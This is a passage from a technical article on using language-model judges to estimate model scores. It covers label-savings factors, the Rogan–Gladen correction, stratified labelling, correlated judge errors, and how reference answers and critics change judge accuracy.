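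The labels for this check must be a random sample that was not used to develop the judge. If a developer adjusts the judge's prompt after looking at its mistakes on those labels, the estimate of ρ² will be too high. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels for each model or condition. At b = 0.9, a sample of 30 contains about three bad outputs, which is too few to reliably distinguish a judge that catches half of all failures from one that catches 90%.

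## Other assumptions behind the limit

The factor-of-two limit assumes that the evaluator doesn't know the judge's true acceptance and true rejection rates, and so must estimate them for each model from the same trusted labels used to estimate the model's score. An evaluator who already knew these rates would need no trusted labels. The limit also assumes that the labelled outputs are a uniform random sample, that the estimator is unbiased and ignores the content of the prompt, and that the goal is to score a single model. Changing any of these assumptions can raise the limit. The limit further assumes an unlimited number of judge verdicts, and dropping that assumption lowers the saving.

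### Known error rates

The judge's overall pass rate, m, depends on the model score b as follows:

m = (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b

As b goes from 0 to 1, m moves in a straight line from 1 − q to p. Someone who knows both endpoints can read the model score off the pass rate:

b = (m + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges. In the running example, with b = 0.9 and p = q = 0.9, the judge passes 82% of outputs, and the formula gives (0.82 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.9.

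If p and q are known exactly, the only error left is sampling noise in the pass rate. With N verdicts, the estimate has variance m(1 − m)/(N(p + q − 1)²), which equals b(1 − b)/(ρ²N). An estimate from N trusted labels would have variance b(1 − b)/N, so each verdict is worth ρ² of a label. In the running example ρ² is 0.39, so 20,000 verdicts give as precise an estimate as about 7,800 trusted labels.

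The label-savings factor has no upper limit here, because the evaluator can keep adding verdicts. A weak judge only means that more verdicts are needed. The weakest judges that Chen and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena votes had p + q = 1.14. If the evaluator knew p and q, about 50 verdicts from such a judge would give as much information as one human vote for a model that wins half its comparisons.

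### Measuring the rates with the same labels

Usually the evaluator doesn't know p and q and has to estimate them from the n labelled outputs. About bn of these are good and show how often the judge passes good outputs. The other (1 − b)n show how often it fails bad ones. Even with unlimited verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen estimate then has variance

[bp(1 − p) + (1 − b)q(1 − q)] / (n(p + q − 1)²)

The expression in square brackets is the part of the verdict's variance m(1 − m) that the label does not explain, a share 1 − ρ². The explained part is b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)², a share ρ². Dividing the variance of the labels alone, b(1 − b)/n, by the variance above therefore gives a label-savings factor of

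ρ²/(1 − ρ²) = τ − 1

Here τ is the weighted estimator's factor with the same judge and the same labels. In the running example τ = 1.64, so Rogan–Gladen has a factor of 0.64. Its estimate from 200 labels is only as precise as one from 128 labels without the judge, so the evaluator would have done better to use the 200 labels alone.

Rogan–Gladen with estimated rates beats the labels alone only if τ is above 2, so it saves no labels when the factor-of-two limit applies. It performs worst with weak judges because it divides by p + q − 1, which is small for them. When Chen and colleagues simulated judges with p = q = 0.6, Rogan–Gladen's confidence intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the weighted estimator's.

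Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, studied the same problem for safety certification, where the evaluator wants to show that a model's failure rate is below some threshold α. Their test translates the threshold into a judge failure rate, using estimates of p and q from a small labelled sample. It then checks whether the judge fails few enough outputs, with a margin for the uncertainty in those estimates. They compared it with a direct test that uses only the labels. With many verdicts and a reasonably large labelled sample, the judge-based test is more likely to certify a safe model if and only if

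(p + q − 1)² > [α²q(1 − q)/(1 − b) + (1 − α)²p(1 − p)/b] / (b(1 − b))

When the true failure rate, 1 − b, is close to the threshold, this condition reduces to ρ² > 0.5, which is again τ > 2. In that case, for a model with b = 0.9 and a judge with p = q, p and q must both exceed about 92.9%. If the threshold is 25% rather than close to the model's 10% failure rate, they must exceed about 94.1%.

Feng and colleagues call the difference between knowing the judge's rates and estimating them the "oracle gap". Suppose a model fails 10% of the time and the certification threshold is 15%. With 100 human labels, both the direct test and the judge-based test certify the model less than half the time. An evaluator who knew the judge's rates were p = q = 0.9 and had 10,000 verdicts would certify it almost every time. More verdicts cannot close this gap, because the remaining uncertainty is about the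 judge's rates.

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, and in their experiments on toxic comments and chatbot answers, every practical method performed worse than the oracle. Tests based on the weighted estimator usually outperformed the test they propose. They accept the weaker performance because their method explicitly estimates both error rates, which helps in choosing a judge.

### Bounds on the error rates

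An evaluator may know a judge's approximate rates without knowing the exact ones. For example, earlier tests may show that p is between 0.88 and 0.92. If q is 0.9 and the judge passes 82% of a very large sample, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a model score between 87.8% and 92.3%. Without the judge, an evaluator would need about 680 human labels to get a 95% margin of error that small.

More verdicts from the judge cannot narrow this range. An error of δ in the assumed value of p shifts the estimate by about bδ/(p + q − 1), while the same error in q shifts it by (1 − b)δ/(p + q − 1). If the model is usually right, knowing how often the judge passes good outputs (p) therefore matters much more than knowing q. In the example, a two-point error in p shifts the estimate by about 2.25 points, and a two-point error in q shifts it by about 0.25.

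Feng and colleagues tested a simple way to combine bounds with labels. They estimated both rates from the labelled sample and moved any estimate outside its bounds to the nearest bound. They tried loose bounds, which assume only that each rate is at least one half, and tight bounds within 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the judge's true values. The bounds made the test more likely to certify safe models, especially with fewer than 50 labels, when the estimates are noisiest. But if the bounds are wrong, the test can certify unsafe models more often than it is supposed to.

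### Rates borrowed from other models

The most tempting way to learn about a judge is from its record on other models. If p and q are the same for every model, evaluators can pool the models' labels to estimate them. Suppose 20 models of similar quality have 200 labelled outputs each. In the running example, pooling all 4,000 labels would make the Rogan–Gladen estimate for each model as precise as one from 2,560 labels of its own. That is 12.8 times the 200 labels each model has, although the same judge saves less than half of the labels when used on one model at a time.

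Lee and colleagues point out a related advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimate. It stays correct in large samples even if the labelled outputs are easier or harder than the outputs under evaluation, provided the judge's p and q are the same for both groups. The weighted estimator is biased in that case because it starts from the average of the labelled outputs.

Ranking models requires even less, because p and q can be unknown. If they are equal across models and p + q is above 1, a better model always has a higher pass rate, so enough verdicts will rank the models correctly. Dorner and colleagues demonstrated this on MMLU with a simulated judge that gives the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. This judge ranked the models almost perfectly, although real judges with much higher accuracy had put them in the wrong order.

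A real judge's errors can depend on which model's output it is judging. If p is two points lower for one model than in the pooled data, that model's estimated score is about 2.25 points too low in the running example. That slightly exceeds the standard error of an estimate from 200 labels. With a weaker judge, for which p + q − 1 is 0.3, the same mismatch lowers the estimated score by 6 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that switching to the weighted estimator does not avoid this problem. Suppose an evaluator has labels for model C but only the judge's verdicts for model A. The weighted estimator takes C's labelled score and adds λ times the difference between the judge's pass rates for the two models (A's minus C's). That difference is p + q − 1 times the difference in true scores, so the estimate is correct only if λ = 1/(p + q − 1).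 With this weight, the weighted estimator becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the running example, this weight is 1.25, while the weight that minimizes variance when A has its own labels is 0.49.

In simulations of two models whose true scores differed by 5 points, Fiedler fixed p + q − 1 at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. Once the second model's value reached 0.6, correcting with shared rates gave a larger bias than using the raw verdicts.

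A comparison on real data gave worse results. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B is 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler used two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, and both separated right from wrong answers much better for Qwen than for Gemma 3. With shared rates, the correction put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The raw verdicts also put Gemma 3 behind, but by only 12 to 13 points. The weighted estimator with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead as 14 to 15 points.

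On mathematics questions, where the two models are nearly tied, the judges' measured rates did not differ clearly between the models. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points, again with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting p + q − 1 for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference. This check requires labels for every model, which reduces the saving from sharing a correction.

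### A judge whose bias happens to be zero

An evaluator who knew that a judge was unbiased could report the judge's pass rate, so knowing this would be as useful as knowing p and q. But as the previous section noted, an unbiased judge can still save no labels, which Dorner and colleagues state as Proposition 8.

For example, a judge could ignore the outputs and pass a random 90% of them. For a model with b = 0.9, the judge's pass rate would be exactly right, and it would agree with the experts on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of outputs. But an output it passes would be no more likely to be good than one it fails.

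The evaluator sees a pass rate of 90% but has to compare the judge's verdicts with trusted labels to know whether to trust it. For this judge, the difference between verdict and label has a variance of 0.18 per output, twice that of the labels themselves. The best weight λ on the verdicts is zero, so the evaluator uses only the labels.

Knowing p and q exactly does not help here either. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, p + q − 1 is zero, so the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by zero. The judge would pass 90% of any model's outputs, so it is unbiased for this model only because the model happens to be right 90% of the time.

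### A limited number of verdicts

With N verdicts beyond the n labelled outputs, the first section's variance formula gives

τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

The best weight λ shrinks by the same factor, 1 + n/N, because the average verdict is now noisy too. For a perfect judge, the formula reduces to τ = 1 + N/n, the total number of outputs divided by the number of labels.

Good judges lose the most when verdicts are limited, as the previous section showed. With nine verdicts per label, a judge with ρ² = 0.5 has a factor of 1.8, compared with 2 if verdicts were unlimited. To reach 90% of the unlimited factor, an evaluator needs 8 verdicts per label if that factor is 2, and 80 if it is 10.

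Generating more outputs is often cheap, but a benchmark may have only a few thousand prompts. An evaluator who cares only about the score on those particular prompts faces the same limit. If the benchmark has ten times as many prompts as there are labels, a judge with ρ² = 0.9 makes each label worth about 5.3 labels without the judge, not 10.

### Choosing which outputs to label

The theorem assumes that the evaluator labels a uniform random sample. But the judge's verdicts are easy to obtain, so the evaluator can collect them first and use them to choose which items to label. The savings can then exceed the factor-of-two limit even without a better judge.

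In the running example, 98.8% of the outputs that the judge passes are good, compared with half of those it fails. A uniform sample of 200 labels contains about 164 passed outputs, nearly all of them good, and only 36 failed ones, which are much less predictable. Suppose the evaluator instead labels 100 passed outputs and 100 failed ones, and weights the two averages by the groups' shares of all outputs, 0.82 and 0.18. The variance is

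0.82² × 0.012/100 + 0.18² × 0.25/100 ≈ 0.00016

For 200 uniformly drawn labels without the judge, it is 0.00045. The label-savings factor is therefore 2.8, compared with 1.64 for the same judge with a uniform sample.

An even split happens to be the best one in this example. In general, the ideal number of labels for each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the labels in it. With unlimited verdicts and this ideal split, the factor is

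τ = 1 / (√(p(1 − q)) + √(q(1 − p)))²

This formula does not depend on the model score b, though the ideal split still does. For the four judges from the first section, each of which agrees with the experts on 90% of outputs when b = 0.9, the formula gives the following results.

| How the judge's mistakes fall, per 1,000 outputs | τ with a uniform sample | τ with the ideal split |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false rejections, no false acceptances | 1.80 | 9.0 |
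| 90 false rejections, 10 false acceptances | 1.64 | 2.8 |
| 50 false rejections, 50 false acceptances | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| No false rejections, 100 false acceptances | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The judge in the first row passes only good outputs, so the ideal split puts every label on the outputs it fails. An evaluator who doesn't know that the passed outputs are all good has to check some of them too. Splitting the labels evenly between the two groups would still give a factor of 4.5.

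These figures are optimistic for small samples. The evaluator needs some early labels to find a good split, and bad outputs are rare among those the judge passes. In the running example, 100 labelled passes contain only about one bad output on average, and in about three evaluations out of ten they contain none. In those cases, the evaluator would conclude that the judge never accepts bad outputs, and a standard confidence interval would be too narrow. The strategy also saves few labels if the judge misses many failures, as the last two rows show.

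Dorner and colleagues discuss a different kind of stratified sampling, which groups prompts by subject. Their optimality theorem still holds within each subject, but a judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger in some subjects and save more than half of the human labels there. They found this to be rare on MMLU.

Lee and colleagues instead label a small pilot set, such as ten good and ten bad outputs, and then decide how many more of each kind to include. For a judge with p = 0.99 and q = 0.7 and a model with b = 0.9, the best split puts about a third of the labels on bad outputs instead of a tenth, which raises the factor for Rogan–Gladen from 1.4 to 2.3. The method requires outputs that the evaluator already knows to be good or bad, for instance from an older dataset, and a judge whose error rates are the same on those outputs as on the new model's.

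### Biased estimators and prompt features

The optimality theorem covers only unbiased estimators, and a biased estimator can be more accurate overall. Suppose an evaluator has 50 labels for a model with b = 0.9 and guesses, based on earlier models, that the score is 85%. An estimate that weights this guess at 42% and the labels at 58% has the same mean squared error as 86 labels alone. But if the guess had been 80%, an estimate with the same weights would have had the same error as only 38 labels alone.

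This kind of gain shrinks as labels accumulate. With 2,000 labels, even the best weight on the 85% guess helps less than adding 2% more labels would. The large-sample optimality result of Chen and colleagues, described in the first section, also applies to estimators that are slightly biased in small samples, such as maximum likelihood, which fits b, p and q together.

Ranking models does not require unbiased estimates either. Dorner and colleagues show that with enough data, the ranking is correct as long as each model's bias is less than half the smallest difference between any two true scores. When leading models are one point apart, that allows a bias of less than half a point.

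Features of the prompt can help more, including in large samples. The theorem uses only the judge's verdict, but the evaluator also knows what each prompt is about. Suppose that half of the answers the judge fails in the running example are on mathematics questions and half are on law questions. In mathematics, 90% of the failed answers are truly bad, while in law only 10% are. If the evaluator ignores the subject, each failed answer has a 50% chance of being bad. Taking the subject into account lets the evaluator predict most of the labels and raises τ from 1.64 to about 3.5.

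This result is consistent with the factor-of-two limit because the subject and the verdict together form a better judge than the verdict alone. Changing the judge's verdict from fail to pass on the law answers it failed would raise the agreement from 90% to 97.2%, well above the model score. Chen and colleagues give the general form of this estimator, which replaces the verdict with the probability that the output is good, given the verdict and the features of the prompt. The evaluator has to learn these probabilities from the trusted labels, which gets harder with more features.

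### Comparing two models

Evaluators often want to know which of two models is better, and by how much. The factor-of-two limit does not apply to this question, because the judge may make the same mistake on both models' answers, and such a mistake cancels out of the difference between their scores.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 prompts. Both are right on 850 and both are wrong on 70. Model A alone is right on 50 and model B alone on 30, so A scores 90% and B scores 88%. Even without a judge, labelling both models' answers to the same prompts reduces the variance of the difference to about 0.08 per prompt, compared with 0.20 if the models had answered separate prompts.

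Now add a judge that rejects 100 good answers from each model, all on prompts where both are right, and makes no other mistakes. For the individual scores, the label-savings factor is 1.8 for A and 1.9 for B. The factor for the difference depends on how many of the mistakes fall on the same prompts:

- If the judge rejects both answers on the same 100 prompts, the difference between its two verdicts always equals the true difference. The factor is then limited only by the number of verdicts.
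- If 90 of the 100 mistakes are on shared prompts, the factor is about 5.
- If none are, it is about 1.4, which is lower than for either score alone.

When two models are compared, judge mistakes that come from the prompt are more likely to cancel. For example, an ambiguous question may lead the judge to reject every correct answer, whichever model wrote it. Mistakes that come from one model's style do not cancel and can add up. In Fiedler's biology comparison, raw verdicts underrated Gemma 3 and overrated Qwen 2.5, so both errors shifted the difference in Qwen 2.5's favor.

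To benefit from canceling errors, the evaluator has to choose the weights for the two models together. Dorner and colleagues derive the best pair of weights from the correlations among the labels and verdicts of both models, but they do not give an upper limit on the saving. They also note that with more than two models, the best weight for model A depends on which model it is compared with, so A gets a slightly different score in each comparison. The ranking may then be inconsistent, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

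## Whether a judge can be more accurate than the model it judges

The factor-of-two limit applies only if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model is right. Theorem 6 assumes this condition and does not prove that every judge of a new model meets it. Dorner and colleagues name exceptions. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, some have plenty of data for training a specialized judge, and many applications use weaker, cheaper models that a stronger model can judge.

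Whether a judge is more accurate than the model it judges depends largely on how it reaches its verdict. Some judges answer the question themselves and pass any output that matches their answer, so their agreement with the experts depends on how well they can do the task. Others check the model's answer directly, perhaps using a reference answer, a database or a test suite, and can correctly judge answers they couldn't have produced themselves.

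### Judges that answer the question themselves

When a task has two possible answers, the judge's agreement equals its accuracy on the task, because it misjudges an output exactly when its own answer is wrong. Such a judge can fall outside the theorem's condition only if it is better at the task than the model.

With more options, a judge can be wrong about the question and still right about the output. If the correct answer is A, the judge believes B and the model says C, the judge fails the output, and it should. Let a be the judge's own accuracy, w the share of questions that both get wrong, and c the share of those on which they give the same wrong answer. Then

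agreement = a + w(1 − c)

As Dorner and colleagues point out, the judge's agreement is therefore at least as high as its accuracy. How much higher depends on how often the judge and the model make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using hundreds of models. On 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random wrong answers.

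The table shows how this affects the savings. It assumes that the judge and the model are each right on 900 of 1,000 questions and that both are wrong on 60. The judge then always makes 40 false rejections, one for each question that only the model gets right. It makes a false acceptance whenever it and the model give the same wrong answer.

| How often joint mistakes coincide | Agreement | τ |
|---|---|---|
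| 100% (two options) | 90.0% | 1.18 |
| 60% (measured, four options) | 92.4% | 1.52 |
| 42% (measured, mostly ten options) | 93.5% | 1.77 |
| 33% (chance, four options) | 94.0% | 1.95 |
| 13% (chance, mostly ten options) | 95.2% | 2.54 |
| 0% (wrong answers never coincide) | 96.0% | 3.15 |

If each question has ten options and mistakes are random, a judge no more accurate than the model could more than double the effective number of trusted labels. It cannot do so at the measured rate at which the judge and model make the same mistake, although its agreement with the model is 3.5 points above the model's score.

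The averages probably understate how often a judge shares a leading model's errors, because more accurate models more often give the same answer when both are wrong. On the four-option questions, Kim and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model raised the rate of such matches by about 5.5 percentage points, while having the same developer raised it by only 2.2 points. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

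For the same reason, adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and a stronger correlation among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. If all ten were equally accurate and every pair had a correlation of 0.21, averaging their verdicts would reduce noise only as much as averaging about 3.5 independent judges, and adding more such judges could never raise that figure to five.

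### When the model is right wherever the judge is

As mentioned in the first section, τ cannot exceed 1.125 if the questions have two possible answers and the model is right wherever the judge is right. This bound comes from Proposition 11 of Dorner and colleagues. Let the judge's accuracy be x, above one half, and let the model be right on a further share δ of the questions, so its accuracy is b = x + δ.

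Every output that the judge fails is good, so its verdicts are slightly informative in reverse, and the best weight λ is negative. The pass rate is 1 − δ, and putting p = x/(x + δ) and q = 0 into the formula for the correlation gives

ρ² = δ(1 − x − δ) / ((x + δ)(1 − δ))

For a given judge, ρ² is largest when the model has corrected half of the judge's mistakes, where it equals ((1 − x)/(1 + x))². This maximum falls as the judge improves, and since x is above one half, ρ² stays below 1/9, which gives the bound on τ. For a judge with 80% accuracy, τ is at most about 1.012, well below this bound.

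The result depends on there being only two answers. Suppose instead the questions are open-ended, the judge is right on 85% of them, and the model is right on the same 85% plus another 5%. If the two never give the same wrong answer, the judge rejects every wrong output and wrongly rejects only 50 correct ones per 1,000 outputs. It agrees with the experts on 95% of outputs, and τ is 2.7. This judge is worse at the task than the model but still more than doubles the effective number of trusted labels. This is consistent with the theorem, whose condition concerns the judge's agreement with the experts rather than its ability to answer the questions.

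Real judges will fall short of this ideal. Models often give the same wrong answer to an open-ended question, for instance by misreading it in the same way. The judge must also recognize when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

### Asking a judge to check the answer

Evaluators often show a judge the model's full answer, with its reasoning, and ask whether it is correct. In principle, the judge then only needs to find a mistake rather than solve the problem. Two large studies examined how well this works when the judge has no reference answer.

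In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and used 21 of the models as judges in the main comparisons. The tasks included Sudoku, logic puzzles, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. Each judge assessed its own answers, answers from other models in its family and answers from models in other families.

Their main measure is the verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It shows how much a system would improve if it kept generating answers until the judge accepted one. The gain also has a simple relation to label savings. Multiplying it by the judge's pass rate m gives the covariance of label and verdict, so

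ρ² = gain² × m / ((1 − m) b(1 − b))

In the running example with b = p = q = 0.9, 98.8% of accepted answers are correct, so the gain is 8.8 percentage points and the formula again gives a ρ² of 0.39. A judge with no gain saves no labels, but one with a small gain can still save a large share of them if the model is nearly perfect, because the gain can never exceed the model's error rate.

Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when judge and model came from different families and the smallest when a model judged itself. Models that were better at solving problems were more accurate judges overall, but they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly fewer of those from other families. The strong reasoning models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, likely because they already check their work as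 they solve. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

The family averages do not show how much of this is due to the judge and the model belonging to the same family. The models from other families that a strong judge is paired with include many weak ones, which leave more mistakes to catch. Lu and colleagues also compared how similar the written solutions of 12 models were. The more a model's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, even when the two came from different families.

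Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for multiple-choice questions that test knowledge. Checking a finished Sudoku grid row by row takes much less work than filling it in, but to check a claim about chemistry or history, a judge needs nearly the same knowledge as to make it. A judge that agrees with the experts more often than a leading model is right should therefore be easier to find in mathematics and logic than in factual recall.

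### Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch

The second study, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), used 15 models and 12 benchmarks with 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language-based reasoning. Each model served as both judge and evaluated model. Every model answered each problem 64 times. The judges then assessed eight answers from each set of 64, half correct and half incorrect where possible, without seeing the right answer.

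Most judges reliably accepted correct answers, especially those written by strong models. But they caught a much smaller share of the wrong answers when evaluating stronger models. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues calculated these rates only on problems where every model had given at least one wrong answer.

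Zhou and colleagues traced the decline to differences in the mistakes that weak and strong models make. Weak models contradict themselves, get basic arithmetic wrong or never state a final answer. The researchers searched 98,782 wrong answers for such surface errors and found fewer in the stronger models' work. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the finished solution looks sound.

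This decline adds to the loss of label savings that a rising model score causes by itself. A judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.7 has a τ of 1.6 for a model that is right half the time. For a model with b = 0.9, the same judge has a τ of only 1.3, because wrong answers are now rare and its 90 false rejections per 1,000 answers outnumber the 70 wrong answers it catches. If q also falls, little of the saving remains. At b = 0.9, a judge that accepts every correct answer has a τ of 2.9 if it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, but only 1.2 if it rejects 17%.

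A judge can therefore seem accurate enough to beat the limit when tested on last year's models, but fail to beat it on this year's. The pattern persisted when Zhou and colleagues used two reasoning models as judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" mode. These judges caught more mistakes on easy problems than on hard ones, but they too were worse at detecting a strong model's mistakes. All the models in the study are now well behind the frontier, so its rates are a poor guide to current judges. The trend matters more, because each new judge also has to assess newer models.

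### Solving ability and judging ability

Zhou and colleagues noticed that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they were asked to check. Checking can therefore still depend on a judge's ability to solve the problem. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its reasoning contained a mistake in its own solution.

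This habit can make a judge less accurate than a coin flip. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always settles on a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer. If the model chooses at random between the two wrong options, the judge also accepts the half of the wrong answers that match its own, so its balanced agreement is 25%. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why judges scored below 50% on the hardest language-reasoning problems. They did not see the effect in mathematics or on questions with ten options, where wrong answers coincide less often.

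Averaged over all problems, a model that solves more problems is also a better judge, but the relation depends on how hard the problems are:

- On problems of medium difficulty it is nearly a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard mathematics problems, better solvers are hardly better judges. In one group of such problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced agreement of about 70%.
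- On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced agreement differed by about 10 points. Knowing the right answer did not guarantee that a judge would recognize a subtle mistake.

By Theorem 12, a balanced agreement of 70% means that ρ² is at most 0.4 and τ at most 1.67. So on the hard problems, where experts' time costs the most, neither judge could have doubled the effective number of trusted labels, however well the model under evaluation performed.

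### What a reference answer adds

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing, rather than solve the problem itself. A weak model can often do this even when the question is far too hard for it to answer.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured how much extra information helps a current frontier model judge answers. The study used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, with correct answers computed from a database of 45,441 experimental records. Qwen3-14B answered each question under six setups, ranging from memory alone to direct access to the database, and got 20.4% right overall. Three judges then assessed all 4,530 answers, first with the reference answer, then with the passages and database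 queries the model had used, and finally with only the question and the answer.

The table shows two of the judges. The last column gives the label savings calculated from the published error rates at b = 0.204 with unlimited verdicts.

| Judge and what it sees | Agreement | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, reference answer | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% | about 30 |
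| Claude Opus 5.5, passages and queries | 86.1% | 8.9% | 33.2% | 1.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, nothing more | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-14B, reference answer | 88.4% | 10.3% | 16.6% | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-14B, passages and queries | 67.7% | 30.1% | 40.9% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-14B, nothing more | 55.2% | 45.7% | 41.1% | 1.01 |

Without the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged 85% of answers from a much weaker model that was right only a fifth of the time. A judge that rejected every answer would have been correct on 79.6%. For a model that is mostly wrong, the theory requires comparing the judge's error rate with the model's success rate. Claude's error rate was about three quarters of the model's success rate, which is too high to halve the number of human labels needed.

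The retrieved passages barely helped because the questions were about whole bodies of research, and eight passages cannot confirm a median over hundreds of devices. Without the reference, Claude's verdicts on comparisons between materials and on trends over time were no better than chance.

Qwen3-14B judged its own answers, and its results fit the pattern that Lu and colleagues found. Only 4.2% of the answers it gave from memory were correct, but when it judged them without a reference, it accepted 67.9% of the wrong ones. It ranked answering from memory first among the six setups. The smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the wrong answers and made the same ranking error.

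The 30-fold saving doesn't apply to this benchmark in practice, because a program can score the answers directly from the database without expensive labels. The figure matters for evaluations in which people would otherwise have to compare each free-text answer with a key. Someone still has to produce the key, but only once per question rather than once per output, since the same reference answer can be used for every model. Here, 755 references were enough to judge 4,530 answers from six systems, and they would work equally well for the next six.

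References also help where no single answer is correct, even if another model writes them. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), judges that compared pairs of responses were accurate 80.3% of the time without a reference. Their accuracy rose to 85.0% with references from Nemo and 83.4% with references from Tulu, both less capable models. For a model that wins half its comparisons, and a judge that errs equally often in both directions, going from 80.3% to 85.0% raises τ from 1.58 to 1.96, which is still below the 2 needed to save half of the human labels.

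An incomplete reference can mislead the judge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. Averaging the scores of several judges does not help, because they all rely on the same incomplete references.

### Tools and critics

Some judges gather their own evidence. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes them from passive judges, which give a verdict based only on the answer and a fixed context. A judge can run a program on test inputs, or pass a proof to a proof checker, without being able to write the program or find the proof itself.

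A judge improves less when it sees only part of the evidence than when it sees the reference answer. When Qwen3-14B had access to the database, it answered 52.6% of the solar-cell questions correctly. Without further information, Claude accepted 46.6% of Qwen's wrong answers, which were hard to spot because they came from real queries and looked precise. When Claude saw the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0%. It could then notice, for instance, that a query had computed a mean where the question asked for a median. By the same conversion, τ for this setup rises from about 1.19 to 1.33. Han and colleagues report that giving the judge the reference answer reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 0.8%.

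A second model can also point the judge to a possible mistake. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, using judges that were worse at the task than the model they judged, which is the situation the theorem describes. On the logic benchmark ARC-AGI-2, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61% of the tasks and its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 29%. A second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and argued for or against the proposed answer.

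The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those pairings, judges who heard the critic scored 14 to 16 points higher on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, than judges who heard only the model's defense of its own answer. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept wrong answers more often when the model is stronger.

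One programming problem was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The judge first tried the sample inputs and accepted a faulty program. The critic then gave a lower bound of 2n − 1 on the sum for n nodes, along with an input that violated it. The judge derived the bound, tried the input and rejected the program. It only had to confirm one specific objection, which did not require solving the original problem.

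In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judges often didn't check its objections. One critic correctly reported that a program failed for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, rejected this by citing a special case that the program did not contain. Every stronger model in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, so Elasky and colleagues conclude that this advantage alone is not enough for a critic to help the judge. The critic must also have information the judge lacks, and the judge must verify it.

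The experiments cover only five pairings, all on tasks where a program could determine the truth. Macro-F1 cannot be converted into τ without the underlying error rates, so it is unclear whether any of these judges could save more than half of the human labels.

### Judges trained for the task

Dorner and colleagues' other exception is a specialized judge trained on many examples of good and bad answers. Such a judge might be more accurate than a general model of the same size, but it learns from the answers of models that existed when it was trained. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this training carries over to judging newer models' answers.

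Researchers divided nine models into two groups by their accuracy on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. The older or smaller models solved 17–26% of the problems, and the newer or larger ones solved 42–50%. For each group, the researchers built pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. They then trained three models with each of three methods to pick the correct answer, which gave nine judges per group.

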